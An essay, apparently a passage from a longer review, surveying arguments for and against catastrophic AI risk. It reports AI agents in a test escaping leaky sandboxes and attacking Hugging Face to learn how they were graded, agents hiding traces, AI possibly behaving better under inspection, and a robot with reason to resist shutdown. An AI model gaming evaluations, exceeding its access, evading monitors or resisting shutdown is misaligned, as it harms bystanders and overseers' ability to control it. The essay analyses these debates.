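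Others object to talk of goals altogether. Newport explains in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay* that the "AI" in Hubinger's warning is an ordinary computer program that repeatedly sends a prompt to a language model. This is a fair description of an agent, but we can't use it to predict what the agent will do. Bengio says that a system behaves "as if" it pursued whatever its training rewarded, and compares this to saying that a plant seeks sunlight. He suggests anticipating more capable agents by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do.

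That advice works only for someone who knows which goal to assume. The video-game model described earlier seemed to have the goal of reaching the coin until researchers moved it, and nobody could have known otherwise from its training record alone. A superintelligent system would raise the same problem, so abstract reasoning about goals can identify a danger but gives little basis for a precise probability. Not knowing what the system will do also gives little reason to feel safe.

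### Would companies really build it?

People who build AI would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so they have a strong reason to stop in time. In 2026, some of them showed signs of wanting to. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated what their escaped agents had done. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that heads of leading companies were calling for a slowdown by mid-September.

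On 28 August OpenAI started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Each company can believe that racing is dangerous and that letting a less careful rival win would be worse. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" for this reason. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* complains that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and then say the race forces them to continue.

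Christiano worries that even a sincere decision to slow down could fail. He says "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. If a company stopped at a dangerous point, a rival could steal its methods and continue. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they have better security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He admits few people share this view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one. So the fourth step depends partly on what people decide, and a confident prediction that nobody will stop could discourage them from trying.

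### Who can see the danger first?

Taking these warnings seriously requires accepting at least one of two ideas about expertise. The first is that people can use theory to identify a danger before there is direct evidence of it, which matters most for the warnings from Yudkowsky and Soares. The second is that people who build a technology see its dangers early, which gives weight to the warnings from Hinton, Bengio, Coxon and Hubinger.

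In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book's theory makes no predictions that could prove it wrong. If a model misbehaves, that seems to confirm the theory, and if it behaves well, it may only be too weak to rebel. Barnett and his co-authors have a personal stake, since critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, but anyone can check their argument. Soares can answer that the July attack on Hugging Face showed parts of the danger in public, though people disagree about what it proved. His reply would be stronger if he and Yudkowsky said in advance which results would make them less worried.

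Past misjudgments of danger don't settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, contrasts Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of dangers that people played down, such as leaded petrol, with predicted disasters that never came, such as Malthus's population collapse. He points out that someone can be overconfident and a serial doom-monger and still be right. A forecaster's bad record is a reason to give their numbers less weight, but their argument still has to be judged on its merits.

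Insiders have information that others lack, because they use models before the public does and know which safety methods have failed. Marks says that the more senior employees are, the more they worry. But people who already feared AI were more likely to join Anthropic. Lambert says that staff at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement, though he concedes that many of them have forecast AI's progress better than he did. LeCun, who helped to build the same technology, isn't alarmed.

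Gold (2026) complains in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, says "10%", the public hears an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Axios reports that people inside a company may use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Hubinger is very well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he says it doesn't, but his job doesn't make him an expert on what will happen in the next ten years.

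## Commentators who think the danger is overstated

People who think the danger is overstated disagree about how AI will develop. Yann LeCun considers language models a dead end. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, and to spread about as slowly. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects it to save the world if regulators don't interfere. Evidence against one of these views may not count against the others. For example, if language models kept improving without limit, LeCun would be wrong, but Narayanan and Kapoor could keep most of their view, and Andreessen would welcome the progress.

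### LeCun and the jet engine

Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Eleven days later in Seoul, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction, according to the South Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (iNews24, 2026).

Across his remarks, he argues that today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, because outside mathematics and programming it mostly reproduces what people already know, and it has a poor grasp of the physical world. He also argues that progress is gradual and happens field by field, so no superhuman machine will appear overnight, and engineers can make each new system safe as they go, as they did with jet aircraft. When something does go wrong, as at Hugging Face in July, he blames bad engineering that somebody can fix.

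Mathematics and programming are a large exception. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) lists some of what AI did in those fields in 2026. AI systems found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Claude can't have copied the proof, because none existed before. The agents also used programming to break into Hugging Face, and AI companies use it to build better AI, so LeCun's exception covers two of the abilities that worry safety researchers most.

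None of this tests LeCun's claim about the physical world, since a machine can prove theorems without being able to pour tea. His 2022 prediction about the object on the table was wrong, but robots may still need a different kind of AI. That would be only partly reassuring, because an AI system can do a lot of damage through computers alone, and it can pay or persuade people to handle objects for it. LeCun is also trying to remove this limitation. His company, AMI Labs, is building "world models", systems meant to predict what will happen around them (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). If he succeeds, he can no longer argue that AI is safe because it doesn't understand the world.

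Progress has been gradual in that it follows a fairly smooth curve. According to Williams, the length of the software tasks that AI completes half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Task length grows about 3.3 times a year if it doubles every seven months, and eight times if it doubles every four. At the four-month rate, it would grow sixteenfold during the European Union's 16-month postponement of its high-risk rules.

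LeCun's argument depends a lot on his comparison with jets. In an early version quoted in Fortune (2023), he compared worries about human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. This is a good reply to people who demand a safety proof for a machine that doesn't exist. But engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Britain grounded the fleet, and engineers pumped water in and out of a fuselage until it cracked, which showed that the cause was metal fatigue. This method works only when failures are small enough to survive and faults don't change while someone looks for them. A capable AI system might fail the second condition by behaving better while it is being inspected.

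In Seoul, LeCun said that the safety of AI depends on proper standards, though in 2023 he opposed rules meant to stall development. These views are compatible because a safety standard isn't a ban on research, but somebody still has to write and enforce the standards.

LeCun has support from the relevant experts on the July attack. He told Forlini that the agents' "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed", and security specialists mostly agree that OpenAI neglected basic precautions. He also said that the agents did exactly what they had been asked to do, but that remark helps his opponents. OpenAI had given the agents a test to do well on, and they attacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them, which nobody had asked them to do. They pursued the score at someone else's expense, which is the fault that Stuart Russell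 warns about. LeCun also says that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which, if true, makes it odd to have no concerns about what they build next.

LeCun's longer-standing answer to the claim that machines will resist control is that people want to dominate because evolution made them that way, and that engineers can give AI systems objectives and guardrails that contain no such wish. But Russell's coffee robot has a reason to stay switched on even if it has no wish to dominate. Guardrails might stop it from acting on that reason if engineers can specify them completely, but the two sides disagree about whether they can.

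"Zero" is a much stronger claim than "probably not". Suppose someone is 90% sure that language models are a dead end, and gives a 20% chance of catastrophe if they aren't. The overall risk from language models is then 2%, which is the highest risk Scott Aaronson would accept. Someone has to be nearly certain that the technology is a dead end to get close to zero, as Cal Newport seems to be. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport states flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI.

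LeCun trusts people who have built and repaired real systems over people who reason about imaginary ones, and he applies this standard to himself too. Angelo (2026) reports in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* that he tells the public to listen to economists instead of chief executives about jobs. Practical experience is a sensible guide to the systems engineers already have. But LeCun thinks human-level AI will need a new design, and nobody, including him, has experience with one.

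### Narayanan and Kapoor: AI as normal technology

Narayanan is a professor at Princeton, where Kapoor is a doctoral candidate. They set out their view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They mean the title as a description of AI now, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. In their view, a normal technology can still do harm. The journalist Derek Thompson summarises them as saying that it is normal for a new technology to create monopolies, destroy some jobs and go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulators catch up.

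Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages: invention, innovation and adoption. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption happens when people and organisations decide to use the products, which usually means changing how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a laboratory breakthrough doesn't make a hospital reorganise any faster. Narayanan's lecture slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give the timescale for transformative effects as "over decades".

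As evidence, they cite a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its makers' tests but missed two thirds of cases in actual hospitals. They also note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If it made each of those hours 25% more productive, total productivity would rise by 0.125% to 0.875%.

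The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals hesitated over sepsis software, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without asking the hospital. In the scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and militaries, and an AI company can use its own model in its research the day it is ready.

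This reply works against part of the argument. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will replace most office workers by next year, but it has little bearing on a danger that begins inside an AI company. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, so they defend their views on safety separately.

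#### Control by degrees

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a range of ways to control an advanced AI system that fall between locking it in a box and having a person approve everything it does. Auditors can test a system before release, monitoring software can alert a person to unusual behaviour, and engineers can give each system access only to what its task requires. None of these methods requires the system to have good values. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

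The AI Futures Project accepts this for weak systems, but compares the problem of securing stronger ones to espionage. A good password keeps out ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence service. The CIA has to worry about whether its own staff are working for Russia, however good its computer security is. A company whose AI system is cleverer than its guards would similarly have to care about what the system is trying to do.

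A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised their view in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They say that known methods would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem. They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. The last admission affects the core of their theory, because the 2025 guide states that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested.

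These commentators also see support for their view in the incidents, because the agents' behaviour became public and drew a fierce reaction while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. If future problems also come to light this early, society will have warning before serious harm occurs. But agents that hid their traces well wouldn't have made the news, and even the ones on the German wiki went unnoticed for two months.

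#### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous capability out of most people's hands, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan think this won't work for AI. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The methods for building AI, however, are public, and rivals can match the best systems within months. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan think export controls delay rivals by a few months at most. A government that insisted on non-proliferation would have to ban openly available models, license new ones and perhaps restrict where researchers can travel.

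They prefer resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their best example is testing tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools have been free for years, and defenders have used them to fix their own programs. For biological attacks, they want companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully, because even a well-informed attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

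Resilience works less well against the worst cases. A software company can repair a program in days, but nobody can immunize eight billion people that fast, and humanity cannot recover from extinction. Even a few months' delay might be valuable if defenders used the time, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept this when they speak well of voluntary evaluations before release. They also admit that the American government is bad at the patient, cooperative work that resilience requires. This makes their policy harder to carry out, though a strict licensing system would need competent officials too.

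"AI as Normal Technology" gives catastrophic misalignment less weight because it considers this a "speculative" risk, one that may really be zero and that research could show to be zero. It compares the risk to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers once gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements all but ruled out an impact. The AI Futures Project responds with the example of early 2020, when people said there was no evidence that a new coronavirus would cause a pandemic. Both examples support research to reduce the uncertainty, but astronomers had years to study the asteroid, and regulators may not have years to study AI if AI research speeds up.

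### Is there a middle ground with *AI 2027*?

Readers often look for a middle position between the two groups. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call this surprisingly hard, because the groups disagree about causes as well as dates. The AI Futures Project expects a capable enough system to overcome the obstacles in its way, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many obstacles lie outside the system, so improving its design cannot remove them. Someone who expects both superintelligence in 2028 and slow adoption has to explain why the system would not overcome the obstacles to its adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if they are wrong, they are probably entirely wrong. They also think that comparing AI to electricity is already the moderate view.

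The two groups can still agree about the next few years. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they signed in November 2025, both expect AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, faster and more cheaply. If such systems arrive and spread within a decade, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful. Both groups also agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that a secret burst of self-improvement would be dangerous.

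Whether known for expecting slow or fast progress, they all also expected that AI systems in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science on their own. If mathematics counts as science, this was wrong within a year. By September 2026, AI had produced a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions with a million-dollar reward each.

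In a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan added a condition to the framework: it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement (Narayanan, 2026). In 2025 he and Kapoor had written that the limits on AI's power would hold even if AI improved itself, though they admitted they would be more likely to be wrong in that case. Narayanan still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

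The best evidence on whether the condition is coming true is METR's estimate that the rate of improvement at Anthropic had doubled. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with programming, "with substantial uncertainty". He also points out that Anthropic commissioned the study and removed the most useful evidence from the published version.

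A doubled rate isn't a discontinuity, so it doesn't meet Narayanan's condition, but that condition may be the wrong one to watch. The AI Futures Project expects growth to become very steep while remaining continuous. Progress could then become too fast for institutions without ever meeting his condition. A threshold for the rate of progress would work better, such as a year in which AI research moves ten times as fast as it did in 2024.

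Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to historical patterns than to detailed scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo's record is some evidence for their approach. In 2021 he wrote a scenario for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but its predictions about society mostly pointed the wrong way, as Kokotajlo conceded. This suggests that his forecasts of AI's capabilities deserve more trust than his forecasts of how the world will use them. But historical patterns are also an incomplete guide, because earlier technologies that spread slowly, such as electricity, could not do research to improve themselves, as AI might.

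### Accelerationists

Accelerationists want people to develop AI as fast as possible. In the best-known statement of this view, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down causes deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Some officials hold a similar view. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future.

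The moral premise is that people who delay a cure are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. Many moral philosophers would object that failing to save someone isn't the same as killing them. But if Andreessen is right that delay counts as murder, reckless haste that causes deaths must count too. About 60 million people die each year, and AI might one day prevent 10 million of those deaths. A year's delay would then mean 10 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.125 percentage points, or one chance in 800, would also save 10 million lives on average. So someone who accepts the premise should support a year's delay if it reduces the risk by more than that.

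The premise therefore favours speed only if AI would save a great many lives soon and delay would do little to reduce the danger. Saving those lives would take more than capable models, because new drugs need trials and hospitals have to adopt them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, a pause in building more powerful models would lead to fewer deaths than Andreessen fears, because doctors would still be learning to use the models they have.

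Some accelerationists argue that markets will keep AI safe. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself*, reports that Socher, whose company Recursive is worth $4.65 billion, counts capitalism among his reasons for expecting no apocalypse. There is a good argument for this, since a company whose product hurts customers will lose them, and the threat of lawsuits makes it careful. But Hugging Face wasn't the customer in the test that led to the July attack, and markets protect bystanders badly unless the law makes companies pay for the harm they do. The argument therefore depends on legislators and courts. Also, no company can pay more than it's worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American agencies use, Anthropic could cover 140,000 deaths at the $1.4 trillion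 valuation it sought for its stock-market launch.

The physicist Michael Nielsen loves technology but rejects this argument. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) asks how people can get the benefits of science while providing enough safety. In a separate talk on superintelligence, Nielsen says the main danger is the power it would give people, because it would make other dangerous technologies easier to create, so his concern doesn't depend on machines rebelling.

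Governments are most persuaded by the argument from rivalry, which is that if the United States slows down and China doesn't, Americans will lose their lead and the world will be no safer. A one-sided pause might have that result. But countries can compete in other ways too, and RAND, an American research organisation, describes five races, including one to use AI throughout the economy and one to manage its large-scale risks. Haste can also set AI back. John Thornhill warns in his Straits Times column *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) that a disaster could provoke public fury and excessive regulation. Something like this happened to nuclear power in Germany, which shut eight reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan and closed its last three in 2023.

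The claim about rivalry also conflicts with the claim that AI is safe. If rivals can match the best systems within months, the country that wins the race gains a lead of only a few months. Accelerationists can answer that a few months would be decisive, because the winner's AI would improve itself too quickly for rivals to catch up. But those who give this answer accept much of the case for worry, because an AI powerful enough to give one country lasting control over the others would also be dangerous if its makers lost control of it.

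Accelerationists trust entrepreneurs over regulators, and their complaint about regulators has merit. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because everyone hears about the deaths when they approve a dangerous drug, while the people who die because they delayed a good one never learn that it could have saved them. Venture capitalists have the opposite habit. They can lose only their stake in a company, while one success can repay it a hundred times, so it makes sense for them to back many risky projects and forget the failures. That is real expertise, but it comes from bets in which the worst outcome is a limited loss. In The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), the economics columnist Martin Wolf, who is not hostile to markets, reaches the opposite conclusion from Andreessen. He expects slowing down to be hard, both practically and politically, but still thinks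 it is the right decision.

### What a sceptic can still claim

The philosopher Dan Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". He doubts that superintelligence will soon transform the world but acknowledges what AI can already do. A responsible sceptic doesn't call today's models fancy autocomplete, predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human thought involves something no machine could copy.

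Williams divides his opponents' view into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will change the world very soon after that. He thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt only on the speed and scale of these changes, not their direction. On these arguments, self-improvement may be slower than people in AI companies expect, superintelligence may be more uneven, and its effects may be more gradual. But he knows of no decisive argument even for this, so he concludes that sceptics have to accept that the other side might be right, and that governments should take that possibility into account.

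One of his reasons for doubt is that extraordinary changes are rare, so predictions of them need extraordinary evidence. This is a sound starting point, but the estimate has to change as evidence comes in. Suppose someone began with a 1% chance that AI would transform the world within ten years, then decided that the progress of 2025 and 2026 was ten times as likely if that prediction was right as if it was wrong. The odds would rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. That person could still call the prediction unlikely, but couldn't reasonably ignore it. The superforecasters who underestimated AI's chances at the Mathematical Olympiad were probably relying on the same rule.

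A sceptic who accepts that AI is heading towards dangerous systems should also change what they want from governments. If those systems are thirty years away instead of three, governments have more time to write standards and train inspectors, but the standards and inspectors are still worth having. LeCun could accept most of this, since he has often said that machines will surpass people eventually.

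### When optimism only mocks

Some sceptics are unhappy with their own side's arguments. A former believer in AI catastrophe, who blogs at The Deep Dish, is embarrassed that most fellow sceptics either say the idea sounds like science fiction or explain why their opponents would want to believe it. C. S. Lewis called the second habit "Bulverism", which means explaining why someone holds a mistaken belief before showing that it is mistaken.

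Yann LeCun mixes argument with personal criticism in the same interview. A security specialist can check his claim that "the sandboxes were leaky", but calling Dario Amodei "deluded" and people who fear AI paranoid gives nobody anything to check. According to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he also complains that talk of extinction has made some high-school students depressed. That is a good reason to speak carefully to teenagers, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false.

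Socher dismisses others' fears as "very creative sci-fi scenarios" disguised as research. His remark is more than a joke only if he can name the step in a scenario that couldn't happen. Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, goes further and defines "doomers" as people whose worry about AI has gone "past the point of rational fear". Under that definition, no doomer could be right, whatever the evidence. Yet a few lines later Higgins concedes that recursive self-improvement is concerning "on the face of it", and could have begun an argument there.

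The software executive Mathias Biilmann, in *Natural pacing through human accountability* (2026), accepts that researchers who say they are afraid mean it, and calls it disingenuous to treat their warnings as a trick to win favourable regulation. He objects to the assumption that AI would go from causing no trouble to killing everyone without any serious accidents in between. He expects such accidents, and wants the law to hold companies responsible for them, as it would hold his own company responsible if its staff attacked a competitor. Someone who fears catastrophe can answer him by explaining why the accidents might not come first, or why companies might not learn from them.

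## Critics who put present harms first

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Kate Crawford dismiss talk of extinction and argue that AI already causes serious injustice, which should be stopped before guarding against a catastrophe nobody has seen. They share Yann LeCun's doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, but unlike him, they think the companies selling today's AI are doing great damage with it.

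Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, formerly of Google's Ethical AI team, told the Californian broadcaster KQED that AI boosters and doomers are two sides of the same coin. Some of these critics also object to Narayanan and Kapoor's more moderate view. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) argues that the pair turn AI into one more step in the march of progress, which leaves people nothing to do but adapt. She thinks people can refuse AI. She admits that her reading may be ungenerous, and it is, since Narayanan and Kapoor made their names by exposing AI products that don't work.

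### People AI has already harmed

In late 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna respond by citing two people from Detroit.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, in front of his two young daughters, because software had matched his driving-licence photo to a frame from a security video of a theft. The detectives admitted the mistake only when he held the printed frame next to his face. In February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff over a stolen car and detained her for eleven hours. She was eight months pregnant and began having contractions in custody. The person in the footage wasn't visibly pregnant. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, as are most of the people such software is known to have misidentified.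 Bender and Hanna's other examples include apps that teenagers use to make fake nude pictures of their classmates.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O’Sullivan added the example of Amazon's warehouses, where handheld devices set workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and automatically fire those who fall behind.

The evidence for these harms doesn't depend on forecasts, and some of them are fairly easy to fix. In 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit with Williams and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone. But a handful of cases doesn't show how common such harm is, which matters when deciding how much money to spend on addressing it.

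### Who gains from talk of extinction

Bender and Hanna call talk of p(doom) "a ruse" to keep people awed by the technology and too distracted to notice what companies do with it. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities in Ireland, thinks that if a product might end the world, its makers can present themselves as the only people able to guard it, and then ask for enormous investment, little regulation and control over the decisions.

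His main example is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman came back while three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that it was about profit all along. The episode is good evidence that financial interests prevailed over oversight at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the people who warned about extinction were pretending. Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to keep the right to criticise the company, so his warnings are unlikely to have been advertising for it.

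Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) add in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. AI could be an exception if fear works as advertising for it, but critics would still need evidence that the fear brings in more money than it costs.

They also doubt the warnings because of how the people who give them behave. In a passage quoted by the design magazine Eye, Bender and Hanna say that people who worry about humanity's future ought to be working to cut carbon emissions, but that there is instead a rush to build bigger models that use more energy. That is a fair complaint against someone like Altman, but it doesn't apply to Nate Soares, who would like to buy up the world's AI chips and refuse to sell any.

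### The ideology behind the race

In 2024 Gebru and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, criticized the beliefs of the people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of what people can. They call these beliefs the "TESCREAL bundle", after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, many people in these movements hope that technology will let humanity redesign itself, spread through space and fill the future with vast numbers of happy beings.

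Gebru and Torres trace this hope to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their distinction between first-wave eugenicists, who tried to control who had children, and second-wave eugenicists, who hoped to improve people with new technology. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute DAIR, racist and ableist attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and its members use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

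The history is worth knowing, but where an idea came from doesn't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation, which fairness researchers use to find racial bias in software. People can also fear losing control of AI without being longtermists.

The bundle also groups together people who want opposite things, such as Marc Andreessen, who wants AI as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky, who wants to shut it down. Torres answers that accelerationists and effective altruists have more or less the same vision of the future. That may be true, but legislators have to decide about the next few years, and the two groups strongly disagree about those.

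Gebru and Torres do have a case about donors' influence. Donors with a particular picture of the future have paid for a lot of AI safety research, and that picture probably affected whose suffering the researchers noticed. Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build AGI and work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Opponents such as Yudkowsky and Soares could readily agree to that, though both sides tend to understate this overlap.

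### The distraction argument

The critics' best-known argument has three premises:

1. Attention, money and legislators' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of them away from present harms.
3. Present harms deserve them more.

If all three claims are true, people should talk much less about extinction. Roytburg and Miller, who measured how rarely the two camps write papers together, call the result of putting extinction first "deferred justice", because victims of discrimination have to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger.

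The premise that attention is limited is obviously true of a Senate committee, which has only so much time on its calendar. It is less obviously true of the public, since a scare can make people pay more attention to AI as a whole.

#### An experiment with 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that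 differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
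| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, and the February group also became slightly more worried about immediate harm. After correction for multiple tests, only the two February results and the June result for existential harm remained statistically significant. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

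The only result that favours the critics is the drop of 0.42 in May, which just missed significance after the correction and didn't recur in June. The published figures imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4 for the June estimate, which is hard to square with a drop as big as May's. Chance alone doesn't easily explain such a wide gap between the two experiments. Half of the May participants were British, and each participant rated only one of the statements, either of which might have made a difference. Hoes and Gilardi conclude, in similar words, that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, and that is about right.

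In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically reduce attention to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, goes further and treats the question as settled.

Her caution is sensible, because a participant can give both dangers a 9, whereas an official with money for one new inspector has to choose. The participants also answered straight after reading five headlines, which is very different from living through months of news about rogue agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that the priorities of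 influential institutions can make documented harms less visible.

Warnings about extinction may not even hold the public's attention very well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They wrote it before Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread widely, though reading a post is very different from writing to a senator.

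#### Laws and money

Swoboda and colleagues examined, at the level of institutions, the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and found it "largely unsupported". They split it into four supposed effects: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each, they asked whether it was happening, whether extinction talk had caused it, and whether it distracted anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. On legislation, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk.

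Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's examples, which are accurate but old. By September 2026, Sinha (2026) was complaining in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety fears had "completely hijacked" the policy debate, and the bills that Sanders, Casar and Khanna proposed that autumn were all about superintelligence or self-improving AI.

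President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI shows how hard it is to settle this dispute by citing laws. Swoboda and colleagues cite it as proof that politicians still cared about bias and fraud. O'Sullivan cites it as proof of the opposite, because its strictest requirements applied to the largest models. Both describe the order accurately, but O'Sullivan wrote as if it still applied, when President Trump had revoked it in January 2025. The revocation removed the sections on civil rights along with those on dangerous models, so hostility to regulation did far more damage to the critics' cause that day than fear of extinction did.

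The European Union delayed its rules for hiring and policing software because technical standards were unfinished, not because concern about future AI risks distracted lawmakers from present harms. The same package of amendments addressed a present harm by banning sexual deepfakes.

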